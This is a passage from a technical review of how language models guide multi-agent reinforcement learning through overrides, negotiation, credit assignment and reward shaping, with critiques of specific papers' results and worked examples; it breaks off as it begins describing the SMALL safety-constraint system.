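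The results for L and T support this concern. Zhu and colleagues attribute LAMARL's weaker performance on these letters to the simple written reward, which works poorly in narrow passages and corners. Without the prior policy, that reward failed to produce good formations. It would probably also have failed to correct a prior policy that led the robots the wrong way. Training with a deliberately faulty prior policy would test this, but the researchers tried only one that had passed the review.

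Giving each robot a different guide makes it less likely that all the robots share an error. Dong, Saint-Germain and colleagues (2026), in *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies*, did this with three simulated robots that each had to reach a goal. Each robot's language model suggests an action, which the learner receives as an input and may reject. The model also sets step lengths and turning limits, which the learner can't reject, but the program keeps these within fixed ranges. The turning limit, for example, must be between 3 and 60 degrees.

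All three robots reached the goal in all 30 rounds. The language models guiding them are not fully independent, because two of the three are versions of Meta's Llama and each model receives the others' policies and reasons after every round. The prompt sometimes includes advice to adopt parts of the most successful policy, so a bad habit that scores well could still spread to the whole team.

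## Wildfire aircraft and robot navigation: language models that choose actions during training

An override puts the guide's actions into the data the learner trains on. Siedler and Gemp (2025), in *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, used this method to train aircraft to fight a simulated wildfire. They wanted people without technical training to be able to steer a team in ordinary language, and used language models to stand in for them.

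### Three aircraft over a burning island

The simulated island is square and surrounded by water. Wind, humidity, temperature and the slope of the ground affect how the fire spreads, but the learners do not observe them. Each of three aircraft flies at a constant speed, and its learner decides how to steer and when to drop water. An aircraft refills by flying over the sea. Each learner receives eight numbers that give the aircraft's position and direction, whether it is carrying water, where the nearest tree is and whether that tree is burning. The learner also receives a small colour image from a downward-facing camera.

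Siedler and Gemp changed the simulator's rewards to emphasize putting out burning trees. They raised the maximum reward for each extinguished tree from 5 points to 1,000, and cut the rewards for collecting water and for wetting healthy trees to 0.1. They also removed a 50-point penalty for letting the fire get close to a village. One policy controls all three aircraft, and PPO trains it for 300,000 steps, or about a hundred full-length episodes.

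Guidance starts with an instruction from one of two controllers. The rule-based controller fills in a template with the positions of the aircraft and the detected fires, and directs each aircraft to its closest fire. The free-form controller prompts a language model for a strategy to extinguish all fires. A separate call to a language model, the mediator, turns either kind of instruction into tasks that each pair an aircraft with a target area such as "top right". Ordinary code then steers the aircraft until it arrives. By default the aircraft keeps its water on the way, so the learner still has to work out when to drop it.

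According to the first version of the paper, the mediator controlled the aircraft for about 200 of every 300 steps. The February 2026 revision gives about 120 of every 200, although one caption still gives the interval as 300. The results are the same in both versions, so the revision presumably corrects the description. The pseudocode matches neither version. Read literally, it overrides every aircraft at every step, because the counter that should end an override never starts counting down.

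### Simple instructions worked best

Siedler and Gemp trained ten teams under each condition, using two small language models, Pharia-1 (7 billion parameters) from the German company Aleph Alpha and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) from Meta.

| Instructions | Language model | Mean episode reward | Tree-extinguishing reward | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 238 ± 14 | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 2.65 |
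| Rule-based | Pharia | 438 ± 43 | 13.75 ± 1.38 | 2.96 |
| Rule-based | Llama | 376 ± 22 | 15.76 ± 1.76 | 3.13 |
| Free-form | Pharia | 372 ± 24 | 5.89 ± 0.79 | 3.99 |
| Free-form | Llama | 331 ± 40 | 6.73 ± 0.81 | 5.72 |

All the guided teams earned more than the unguided ones. With either language model, rule-based instructions did better than free-form strategies on both measures. The ranges for episode reward overlap slightly, but the tree-extinguishing reward was about 2.3 times as high with rule-based instructions. The paper doesn't explain how the two measures relate. A single tree can be worth 1,000 points, so the tree-extinguishing figure is probably an average on a different scale.

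In the abstract of the first version, Siedler and Gemp wrote that free-form guidance had the stronger impact, which contradicts this table. They revised the abstract to credit rule-based interventions with "the strongest gains", but their conclusion still contains the older view that guidance by language models surpassed "rule-based" baselines. They also suggest that Pharia is better with structured instructions and Llama with free-form ones. But with both kinds of instruction, Pharia had the higher episode reward and Llama had the higher tree reward.

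The sample strategies in the appendix may explain the rule's lead. The rule sent every aircraft straight to a fire, whereas Llama often directed them to surround it. In one example with a fire in the bottom right of the map, Llama sent the three aircraft to the centre left, the centre right and the bottom left. Surrounding a fire can make sense if the aircraft wet the healthy trees in its path, but wetting them earned at most 0.1 points per tree here. One of Pharia's strategies assigned the aircraft to three separate fires, although all the sample observations in the appendix list only one.

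The best results therefore came from the condition that relied least on the language model's judgement. A few lines of ordinary code could find the closest fire and steer towards it. Siedler and Gemp did not include such a controller, so their experiments show that overrides helped, but not that a language model was needed to produce them.

They also trained teams of four, five and six aircraft with rule-based instructions. Performance fell gradually as teams grew, but guided teams stayed ahead of unguided ones, and the relative gap widened. They did not try free-form strategies with these larger teams.

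### How an override distorts PPO

PPO limits each update through the ratio between a stored action's new and old probabilities:

r = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

It then maximises the smaller of r × A and clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A, where A is the action's advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearer limit. The calculation assumes that the learner drew the action from π_old, but during an override the mediator chose it.

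The revised paper states that the training program stores the mediator's actions as "regular transitions" and that the updates "remain fully on-policy". On-policy learning means learning from actions that the current policy chose, so the updates can't be on-policy for the steps where the mediator overrode the policy.

A simplified case with two actions shows the effect. A learner steers left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and both directions are equally good. A teammate then puts out a tree, and the team earns 2 points more than the critic predicted. The advantage is +2 whichever way the learner steered. If the learner chose for itself, the expected change in the score for "right" would be proportional to

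0.1 × (1 − 0.1) × 2 + 0.9 × (0 − 0.1) × 2 = 0

The teammate's success would reinforce both actions, and the effects would cancel out. If the mediator always steers right, the change is instead

1 × (1 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.8

The learner becomes more likely to steer right, although right was no better than left. If the teammate had done worse than expected, the learner would have become less likely to steer right, again without good reason. Early in training, a team that the mediator leads to fires will often do better than a barely trained critic predicts, so most of these errors should reinforce whatever the mediator did.

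A correction would divide by the mediator's probability of choosing the action, which is 1 in this example. The overridden step would then count for a tenth as much. But no correction can supply the missing trials of steering left.

The ratio also depends on which old probability the program records, and the paper doesn't specify this. If the program looks up the learner's probability for the mediator's action, the ratio starts at 1. If it records the probability of the action that the learner had proposed and then swaps in the mediator's action, the ratio starts at 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. The consequences for one batch would be:

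| Recorded probability | If steering right has a positive advantage | If it has a negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, for the mediator's action | Its probability can rise to 0.12 before the limit applies | Its probability can fall to 0.08 |
| 0.9, for the learner's own proposal | Its probability can rise with no effective limit | No change, because the ratio is already below 0.8 |

In the second case, PPO would learn from the mediator's successes and ignore its mistakes.

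Reinforcing overridden actions can also be useful. Suppose the mediator flies an aircraft to a fire and hands back control, and the learner drops its water ten steps later. With Siedler and Gemp's settings, an action's advantage includes about 54% of an unexpected reward that arrives ten steps later, and about 5% of one that arrives fifty steps later. The mediator's last few turns towards the fire therefore get some of the credit, and the learner may begin to make them by itself.

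One safer way to learn from a guide's actions is to leave overridden steps out of the policy update, which *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes as typical for methods like PPO. The learner then trains only on its own steps, but it still benefits because the guide's actions bring it to useful states. Another way is to use an off-policy method, as the paper's own system, GuidedSAC, does. Its critic estimates how good an action is regardless of who chose it, and the policy shifts towards actions with high estimates, so overridden steps are valid training data.

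Ma and colleagues proved that GuidedSAC converges to the best policy if, in every state, the mixture of guide and learner does at least as well as the learner alone. A suboptimal guide can meet this condition if it does better than the learner whenever it intervenes. The proof covers a single learner. In a team, old data would also reflect how teammates behaved before they changed, so even an off-policy critic could learn from outdated results.

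### Whether the aircraft can manage alone

Siedler and Gemp report rewards from training, when the mediator flew the aircraft more than half the time. They report no test with the mediator switched off, so the higher rewards could come from better learners, the mediator's own steering, or both.

The learners are likely to depend somewhat on the mediator because its prompt combines the positions of all the aircraft with the fires that any of them has detected, while each learner observes only its nearest tree and the ground below. Over healthy forest, a learner's observations may be the same whether the fire is to the left or to the right. The mediator steers left in one case and right in the other, so training on both can at best teach the learner a compromise. The critic also learns how much reward to expect when the mediator will soon take over again, and those expectations may be too high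 without the mediator.

The abstract also states that interventions early in training speed up learning and raise final performance. A direct test would be to guide a team for, say, the first 30 episodes and then stop for the other 70, but the paper describes no such condition.

Siedler and Gemp warn that a language model may pick up biases from its training data, and that these "could result in suboptimal or harmful behaviours, particularly in critical tasks like wildfire suppression". They call for rigorous testing in controlled settings, but they did not test their own guides or learners for bias. Austin and colleagues found that the wording of options can sway a language model, so a mediator might send aircraft to the "top right" more often than the fires justify. Counting visits to each area, with and without the mediator, would show whether this happens and whether the learners keep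 favouring that area.

The experiments provide little evidence about safety either. Siedler and Gemp removed the penalty for fire near the village, so the learners had no direct incentive to protect it. The appendix includes charts of crashes and of fires near the village for the teams guided by Llama, but Siedler and Gemp don't mention them when discussing the results.

### MARLIN: robots that negotiate a plan

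Siedler and Gemp's mediator intervenes on a timer, however well the learners are doing. *MARLIN* (Godfrey, Hunt and Soorati, 2024) instead compares the guide's results with recent training results and switches between the guide and the learners. In the main task, two robots start at opposite ends of a narrow corridor and have to swap places. They can't pass each other in the corridor, so one must pull into a side slot or take another path. The researchers tested five layouts.

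Each robot has its own copy of a language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One robot, the leader, proposes a move. The robots then take turns to criticise and revise the proposal until they agree or reach the message limit. They make the agreed moves, receive new positions and negotiate again. The program saves the resulting plan and replaces it if a later one performs better.

The alternative is an ordinary policy that MAPPO trains. It observes only the robot's own position and goal, and chooses between waiting and moving in one of four directions. Godfrey and colleagues measure a team's performance as the average over its N robots of

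max(0, 1 − dᵢ / Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is robot i's distance from its goal at the start and dᵢ its distance at the end. A score of 1 means that both robots arrived.

For the first m episodes the learned policy acts, and for the next m the robots negotiate, which gives an average score for each method. From then on, the program applies these rules at the start of every episode:

1. If it has a saved plan with a score of 1 for the current state, it uses negotiation, which means following that plan.
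2. If the recent average score is below the average for negotiation, it also uses negotiation.
3. Otherwise, the learned policy acts.

Halfway through an episode, the program has a 10% chance of switching to the other method. MAPPO trains on all the steps, including those the language models chose, so it faces the same mismatch as PPO in the wildfire experiment.

The paper doesn't discuss one consequence of the first rule: if every episode begins from the same positions, a single perfect plan is enough to keep the guide choosing actions for the rest of training. The learned policy would then act only after one of the occasional switches halfway through an episode. Yet Godfrey and colleagues describe negotiation as help for the policy before it has learned to act well.

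The second rule is also a weaker test of the policy than it seems, because the recent average includes episodes in which the robots followed negotiated plans. A run of good plans can therefore raise the average enough to switch control to a policy that is still poor. The policy's failures then lower the average until the robots return to negotiation.

### Faster at first, with mixed results at the end

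The table shows average scores in simulation after 100 and 1,600 training episodes:

| Layout | MAPPO, 100 | MARLIN, 100 | MAPPO, 1,600 | MARLIN, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two slots, asymmetrical | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Two slots, symmetrical | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| One slot | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Two paths | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Maze | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

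After 100 episodes, MARLIN was clearly ahead in every layout except the maze. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that the language models had more trouble reasoning about the route there. By the end of training, MAPPO had nearly caught up in three layouts and overtaken MARLIN in the one with two paths. In the latest version of the paper, Godfrey and colleagues accordingly claim "limited impact on the final performance".

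The maze result is puzzling because MARLIN had its largest final advantage in this layout, even though it had helped least there early in training. The researchers repeated the layout with two physical robots, testing the policies ten times at each stage of training. MARLIN again learned faster, but this time MAPPO caught up and finished slightly ahead. The large final advantage in simulation may therefore not be a general effect of negotiation. The physical test was also somewhat lenient, since the researchers discarded trials in which position-estimate errors had carried the robots out of the maze.

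These results give better evidence about learning than the wildfire rewards do, but they don't show whether the robots can navigate without the guide. The paper refers to "policy performance" in the physical tests, which suggests that the learned policy was acting alone. For the simulations, it describes evaluating the "combined hybrid system" but doesn't state whether saved plans remained available.

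Godfrey and colleagues also tried smaller or older language models that could run on a local server. Plans from TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) scored 0.153 on average, and plans from Mistral 7B scored 0.200. The researchers blame the models' short context windows, which cut off the earlier parts of a negotiation. In a separate warehouse simulation with more robots, pairs negotiated only when they met in a passage too narrow for them to pass each other. The robots otherwise moved at random, so the simulation tested negotiation, not learning.

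### When each system trusts the guide

In GuidedSAC, a language model called the advisor reviews a replay of the latest episode, including images, and judges whether the learner needs help. If so, a second model writes a program that corrects the learner's actions.

| System | When the guide acts | What returns control to the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Siedler and Gemp | At fixed intervals | The aircraft reaches its target or the time runs out |
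| MARLIN | When a saved plan is perfect or recent scores are below negotiation's average | Higher recent scores, unless a perfect plan exists |
| GuidedSAC | When the advisor judges that the learner needs help | The advisor's judgement that the learner is good enough |

If the wildfire mediator were bad at the task, it would still go on overriding the aircraft until training ended, whatever the results. GuidedSAC's convergence proof requires that the guide improve on the learner, and Ma and colleagues consider this reasonable because the advisor can always decline to intervene. But an advisor with a mistaken idea of good driving or walking may also misjudge the replay. Ma and colleagues limited interventions to set periods of training in their simplest tests, which included card and grid games. This limited the guide's influence regardless of what the advisor concluded.

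MARLIN has the best protection against a guide that simply plans badly. With plans as poor as TinyLlama's, the average for negotiation would be about 0.15. The learned policy would soon exceed that and take over, with m episodes wasted.

The score does not filter out preferences that have no effect on whether a plan works. The same robot always leads in these experiments, and it may well start by proposing that the other robot wait in the side slot. If that plan works, it scores 1, as it would with the roles reversed. MARLIN then saves the plan and reuses it whenever the robots start from the same positions, so the learners see many examples of one robot giving way and few of the other doing so.

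## Language models that assign credit and set rewards

A mask or an override changes which actions a team tries. A guide can instead change the reward, which determines what behavior training reinforces. If that reward is wrong, more training reinforces the wrong behavior.

### Handing out subgoals or credit

One way to avoid the credit assignment problem is to give each agent its own job in advance. *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment with Pretrained Language Models* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes SAMA, a system that prompts a language model to reason step by step about a task. The model proposes goals, splits them into subgoals, assigns them to the agents and revises the plan after reflecting on it. Each agent trains a policy that takes its subgoal as an input. The researchers tested SAMA on the cooking game Overcooked and the strategy game MiniRTS, where rewards are rare. It learned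 from considerably fewer trials than earlier methods that generate subgoals automatically. But an agent with a badly chosen subgoal can learn to carry it out perfectly without helping the team.

The alternative is to let the agents act and divide the reward afterwards. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective and Explainable Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Nagpal, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the central critic. Its prompt describes the environment, the data and the critic's role. It also defines two common faults, in which too few or too many agents attempt a joint task. The critic receives a batch of the team's observations, actions and rewards, and returns a number and an explanation for every agent at every step. A short program extracts and normalises the numbers, and each agent's policy learns from that agent's numbers.

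These credits replace the team's reward in training. The critic can also give credit for intermediate steps that the environment doesn't reward, which helps when success is rare. Nagpal and colleagues report that their method, LLM-MCA, far outperformed earlier methods such as QMIX and MAPPO. Their tests included a robotic warehouse, a simulation of assembly in space, and Level-Based Foraging, where some food is too heavy for one agent to collect.

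### When the wrong agent gets the credit

Take robots A and B again, which move boxes to a depot. A always delivers one box, and B can stand still or carry a second. Suppose the critic regards keeping out of A's way as good teamwork and divides the reward like this:

| B's action | Team's reward | Credit for A | Credit for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Carries a box | 2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

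The credits in each row add up to the team's reward, so checking the totals would not reveal that B gets more credit for standing still than for carrying. If B currently chooses each action half the time, the expected change in its score for standing still is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = +0.05. With the shared reward it would be 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.25, so B would learn to carry. A's credit is misleading too. It more than triples when B carries, although A did nothing different, so training reinforces whatever A happened to do in those trials.

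The noise in a shared reward averages out for B over many trials, but the error from a critic that misjudges B the same way every time does not. The explanations could help a person notice the error, but the program that trains the agents uses only the numbers.

Nagpal and colleagues found a related problem in their critic. The credit it assigned often reflected an implicit plan for which agent should do what, and an agent that departed from this plan lost a lot of credit, which made training unstable. Suppose two agents can collect two equally good pieces of food, one on the left and one on the right. The team earns the same reward whichever agent takes which piece, but the critic can give more credit for one arrangement than the other. The learners would then inherit the critic's convention, just as Bob inherited a code from GPT-J in Say-Select.

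The researchers responded with an extended version, LLM-TACA, in which the critic also passes each agent its task, usually as a short list of whole numbers. During training, the program replaces more and more of these inputs with zeros so that the agents can eventually act without them. Nagpal and colleagues report that the extension improved performance further. It settles the disagreement by telling the learners the critic's plan, which helps if the plan is good but also makes a poor plan easier to learn.

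### Rewards for reaching key states

In *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ask the language model for just a few key states on the way to success, such as one agent standing on a switch that opens a door for another. For each key state, the model writes a function that returns 1 if the team has reached it and 0 otherwise. Their system, LEMAE, usually needs no more than three calls to the model per task. The learners earn extra reward for getting closer to the next key state, with distance measured only in the variables that state's function uses.

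In simple movement tasks, LEMAE's teams reached their first success up to ten times faster than teams trained with other methods. In StarCraft scenarios that reward only victory, they matched or beat teams that received detailed rewards throughout the game. Performance stayed strong when Qu and colleagues removed some key states and added distracting ones. LEMAE records the order in which teams reach key states and drops branches that don't lead to success, so it can discard useless suggestions based on results in the task. However, it would probably keep a key state that leads to success by a slow route.

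### A language model's view of who should coordinate

A guide can also influence which teammates an agent takes into account. In *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna, 2026), a hand-written program describes each agent's observation in a sentence. A language model reads all the sentences and returns a table that gives each pair of agents a number between 0 and 1. A higher number means the two have more to gain from coordinating. A neural network uses the table to set how much of each agent's information it combines with that of its teammates.

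Before that, the program makes the table symmetric, scales each row to add up to 1, and gives every agent full access to its own information. Because of the scaling, the table can show which teammates matter most to an agent, but not whether the agent needs to coordinate at all. Suppose the model assigns 0.9 to the pair of agents 1 and 2, 0.1 to each pair that includes agent 3, and zeros on the diagonal. The row for agent 3 is (0.1, 0.1, 0), which becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0). The original values made agent 3 nearly independent, but after scaling it receives as much total weight from its teammates as the other two do.

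Gupta and colleagues tested five language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on four cooperative movement tasks. They compared the method with independent learners and with several ways of learning the links from experience, including Action-Graph Policies. They report better performance with the language model's tables and found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters was large enough. This design doesn't change the reward, so learners can still find out that a teammate's information is useless. A zero in the table is harder to correct because it blocks the direct exchange between two agents, much as a mask blocks an action.

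### Extra reward that keeps the best policies the same

Adding reward along the way is risky because learners may collect the extra reward and neglect the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of reward shaping that avoids this. It starts from a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number for how promising it looks. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

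F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A robot gains reward when it enters a promising state and pays it back when it leaves. Over three steps from s₀ to s₃, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ cancel. If the episode ends at s₃ and the potential there is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term is the same for every policy that starts at s₀, so the extra reward can't make one policy better than another. In tasks that never end, the last term shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded. For the same reason, shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state s by Φ(s), so the best action stays the same.

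*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the result holds even if the potential is badly wrong. This makes potential-based shaping attractive for language models, whose errors are hard to predict. Lin (2025), in a thesis on language-model feedback for single agents and teams, notes that such errors lead to poor performance and proposes a potential-based reward to handle them.

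A bad potential can still slow learning, because the theorem covers only which policies are best, not how quickly a learner finds them or whether it finds them at all. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes experiments with neural networks in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved learning, although in theory it should make no difference.

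For teams, the guarantee is that shaping neither creates nor removes Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Everyone driving on the left is one such equilibrium, and everyone driving on the right is another. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that shaping can still change which equilibrium a team reaches, because it changes what the agents try. A language model that supplied the potential could therefore pass on a bias toward one convention, or steer the team into a worse equilibrium, without violating the theorem.

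### Reward weights that keep changing

A person who supervises a team may want to change its priorities during training, for example from speed to safety. Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a language model keeps translating such instructions into new reward weights. They defined five features of a state by hand. In Simple Spread, where three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding, the features measure closeness to landmarks, coverage by the whole team, collision avoidance, spacing and speed. Qwen 2.5, a model with three billion parameters, reads the instruction and gives each feature a weight from 0 to 5. The potential is the weighted sum

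Φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₅φ₅(s)

The learners use QMIX, which trains from a replay buffer, a store of past episodes from which it repeatedly draws samples. The buffer here holds 5,000 episodes, and each run lasts 100,000. Keddouri and colleagues trained teams in four ways:

- without shaping
- with new weights from the language model at every episode
- with weights frozen within each of several long phases
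- with smoothed weights, each new set being 20% the model's latest answer and 80% the previous weights

They used five random seeds for each combination of method and environment. The other environments were Level-Based Foraging and a small StarCraft battle with three marines on each side. The table gives the average success rates in percent, with standard deviations:

| Weights | Simple Spread | Level-Based Foraging | StarCraft |
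|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 74.4 ± 5.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 98.8 ± 0.5 |
| New every episode | 15.2 ± 3.0 | 95.0 ± 2.4 | 96.4 ± 4.3 |
| Frozen within phases | 84.1 ± 4.6 | 94.4 ± 1.5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 |
| Smoothed | 86.7 ± 2.7 | 95.9 ± 1.7 | 99.9 ± 0.1 |

In Simple Spread, unsmoothed updates badly hurt the team's performance, leaving success rates between 11.7% and 18.0% for all five seeds. In Level-Based Foraging, every kind of shaping raised the success rate from near zero to near 100%, though collecting one of the two pieces of food was enough for a run to count as successful. The StarCraft team had almost no room to improve, and its gain of 1.1 points is not statistically significant.

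Keddouri and colleagues suggest that the harm from changing weights depends on how well the team does without shaping. Changing weights are harmless when the team otherwise fails, dangerous when it is fairly competent, and merely unhelpful when it is nearly perfect. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested only one environment of each kind, and the three also differ in many other ways.

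The study also lacks a comparison team trained with fixed weights that a person chose. The researchers acknowledge that such weights would plausibly have solved Level-Based Foraging too. People wrote the features, which contain most of the knowledge about the task. The experiments therefore show that shaping with these features can help a great deal, but not that the language model's choice of weights helped.

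### How stored rewards go out of date

The replay buffer stores each step with the reward the learner received at the time, so the old rewards stay in the buffer when the weights change. This can mislead a learner even if the weights change only between episodes, as a small example shows.

A robot can reach a doorway by a left or a right path, and the episode ends one step after the doorway. Both paths earn the same task reward, which we can set to zero, and there is no discounting. Under the old weights, the doorway has a potential of 4. Under the new weights, its potential is 0. All other states have a potential of 0 throughout. Early in training the robot always takes the left path, and after the weights change it always takes the right one. The buffer holds equal numbers of both kinds of episode:

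| Stored episode | Reward for reaching the doorway | Reward for leaving it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, old weights | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| Right path, new weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each episode adds up to zero, as the theorem requires. But a Q-learner keeps one estimate for leaving the doorway, however the robot got there, instead of adding up whole episodes. That estimate is −2, the average of −4 and 0. The left path then appears to be worth 4 − 2 = +2 and the right path 0 − 2 = −2. The learner prefers the left path by four points only because it took that path while the old weights applied.

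If the robot had used both paths equally often under each set of weights, the result for both would be 2 − 2 = 0. Old rewards therefore mislead the learner only when its behaviour changed along with the weights, which is likely because learners change their behaviour throughout training. The learner could then inherit a bias from priorities the guide no longer has, at least until new episodes replace the old ones in the buffer.

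The remedy is to recompute the extra rewards whenever the learner draws an old episode. With the new weights, all four rewards in the table become zero and both paths are worth the same. Bahrpeyma explains that this works only if both terms, γΦ(s′) and Φ(s), come from the same current potential. Updating only one of them breaks the cancellation. Even with correct recomputation, the learning problem changes whenever the weights do, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the learner will adapt. Keddouri and colleagues write that learners like theirs do not store the data needed for recomputation. But QMIX normally stores the full state for its mixing network, and five feature values per state would take up little extra space.

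### Does the potential have to stay fixed?

Keddouri and colleagues call a fixed potential a necessary condition for the guarantee. Devlin and Kudenko had proved in 2012 that it isn't. If the potential changes with time t, the extra reward only has to be

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. Each state's potential then enters the sum twice with the same value, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels as before. The total is −Φ(s₀, t₀), whatever the agent does. Devlin and Kudenko also tested random potentials that never settled down, for one agent and for several, to illustrate that the guarantee survives.

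Keddouri and colleagues base their argument on a different formula, which calculates both terms for a step from the potential at that step. Suppose a doorway's potential is 2 when a robot enters, and the weights then change so that the potential becomes 5. Under their formula, the robot gains 2 points on entering and loses 5 on leaving, a net loss of 3. Under Devlin and Kudenko's formula, it loses 2 on leaving, because that was the doorway's potential when it arrived.

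The difference between the two formulas shouldn't matter in these experiments, because the language model supplied new weights only between episodes. Within an episode, both formulas give the same rewards, which cancel out. Keddouri and colleagues describe Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 result as limited to on-policy learning, but Devlin and Kudenko analysed Q-learning, which is off-policy. Their proof doesn't cover a replay buffer containing old rewards, which adds another way that changing weights could bias these learners.

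Both versions of the guarantee also require the potential to be zero when an episode ends, and Keddouri and colleagues don't mention setting it to zero. An episode of Simple Spread lasts 25 steps. If training treated step 25 as the end, about 78% of the final state's potential would remain in the total with their discount factor of 0.99. The agents would then earn a bonus for finishing in a state to which the current weights give a high potential, and it would differ from episode to episode.

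### What caused the collapse

The paper lists four possible causes: the broken guarantee, the old rewards in the buffer, a target that moves faster than the learners can follow, and unstable value estimates. It doesn't measure them separately. Several of its results suggest that old rewards are not the whole explanation.

Smoothing should do little about old rewards. With the 80/20 rule, only about 1% of the previous weights remains after 20 episodes, so if the supervisor changes the instruction, the buffer of 5,000 episodes fills up with outdated rewards almost exactly as it would without smoothing. Smoothing does reduce quick variation between one answer and the next. If the answers scatter randomly around an average, the 80/20 rule cuts their standard deviation to a third. In a preliminary run with a single seed, a 50/50 rule also ended at 85% success, although the previous weights fade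 within a few episodes under that rule. In the same series, a 10/90 rule ended at 42% and a 30/70 rule at 57.5%, so one seed per rule is not enough to establish a pattern.

Keddouri and colleagues also replaced QMIX's mixing network with simple addition of the agents' values, the method of Sunehag and colleagues, and kept the buffer and the shaping the same. In Simple Spread, success was 80.0% without shaping, 75.2% with new weights every episode and 81.6% with smoothed weights. Changing the weights every episode therefore lowered success by about 5 points, well within the variation between seeds, compared with 59 points under QMIX. If outdated rewards alone had caused the collapse under QMIX, it should have happened here too. Perhaps QMIX's mixing network amplifies small inconsistencies in the rewards.

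The most puzzling result came when Keddouri and colleagues continued training a finished Simple Spread team, which had 80% success, under new instructions. For each instruction, they set the weights, held them constant and trained for another 5,000 episodes. Success fell to 0% with an instruction to rush to the landmarks, 0.5% with one to avoid collisions and 0% with one to coordinate as a team. They interpret this as more evidence against changing the reward late in training. But the weights did not change during these episodes, and a fixed potential should leave the best policies as they were. The cause could be the way training restarted, for example with an empty buffer. Training for another 5,000 episodes with the old weights would have tested this, but the paper reports no such run.

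The shaping rewards were also small, at about 5% of the ordinary reward. In one evaluation, the team's ordinary reward totaled −31.74 over 25 steps, or about −1.27 per step, so the shaping reward would be around 0.06 per step. That may still be enough to change an agent's choice, because the average gap in estimated value that the researchers recorded for this team's decisions was only 0.027. However, the two numbers are not strictly on the same scale because QMIX uses a mixing network.

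Keddouri and colleagues propose varying the buffer size and the time between updates. Recomputing the stored rewards would be a more direct test. If success in Simple Spread stayed near 15%, old rewards could not be the main cause.

A similar system, *LLM-ALSO* (2026), has a language model adjust the weights of six shaping components in Level-Based Foraging between training stages. It switches the shaping off during evaluation and reports only the original reward, so a team can't appear better merely because the language model made the reward easier to earn.

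### MAESTRO: small gains for traffic lights

*MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025) tests a broader form of guidance on a simulation of 16 junctions in Hangzhou. The learners use MADDPG, as LAMARL's robots do. GPT-4o-mini writes traffic scenarios that get harder as the learners improve. In the full version, it also supplies a prior policy and sets the weights in a ready-made reward formula, which can cover delay, queue length and how often the lights switch. The penalty for straying from the prior policy falls steadily from 0.5 to zero by the last of the 200 training episodes.

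Wu trained three versions with four seeds each and measured the average return, meaning the total reward per episode, over the last 20 episodes:

| Scenarios | Reward and prior policy from the language model | Average return | Relative variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | No | 157.04 | 1.95% |
| Cautious | Yes | 158.87 | 0.76% |
| Freer | No | 160.23 | 2.95% |

With the same kind of scenarios, the language model's reward and prior policy together raised the return by 1.2%. The version with freer scenarios but without that reward or prior policy did slightly better still. Wu emphasizes consistency more, since the full version varied least and its worst seed beat the average of the version with cautious scenarios alone. Four seeds are few for comparing variability, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the reward and the prior policy.

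The improvement looks larger when measured in seconds of delay. For one seed, the full version reduced average delay from 472 to 378 seconds, and the version with freer scenarios reduced it to 341. But all three average returns are below 165, the figure that Wu gives for a competent controller with fixed timings. Because the difficulty changed during training and differed between seeds, the learners may have faced harder traffic than that controller did, and the three versions are harder to compare with each other.

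MAESTRO's extra reward is not the difference of a potential, so the theorem doesn't protect against bad weights chosen by GPT-4o-mini. If it penalised switching too heavily, for instance, the lights could learn to keep a main road green while drivers on side roads waited. The ordinary reward could correct this, but the language model's part has a weight of 0.18 to 0.38, depending on difficulty. GPT-4o-mini can also revise the formula during training, but MAESTRO stores the combined rewards in a replay buffer, so learners can keep training on rewards from an old formula.

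## SMALL: safety rules in plain language as limits on a team

Most guides are meant to help a team learn faster or score higher. *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to make a team safer. Its system, SMALL, turns a written rule into a penalty for learners that seem to break it. It is for people who can state a rule, such as keeping left unless overtaking, but can't express it as a mathematical function.

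### From a sentence to a predicted cost

SMALL calculates the penalty in six steps:

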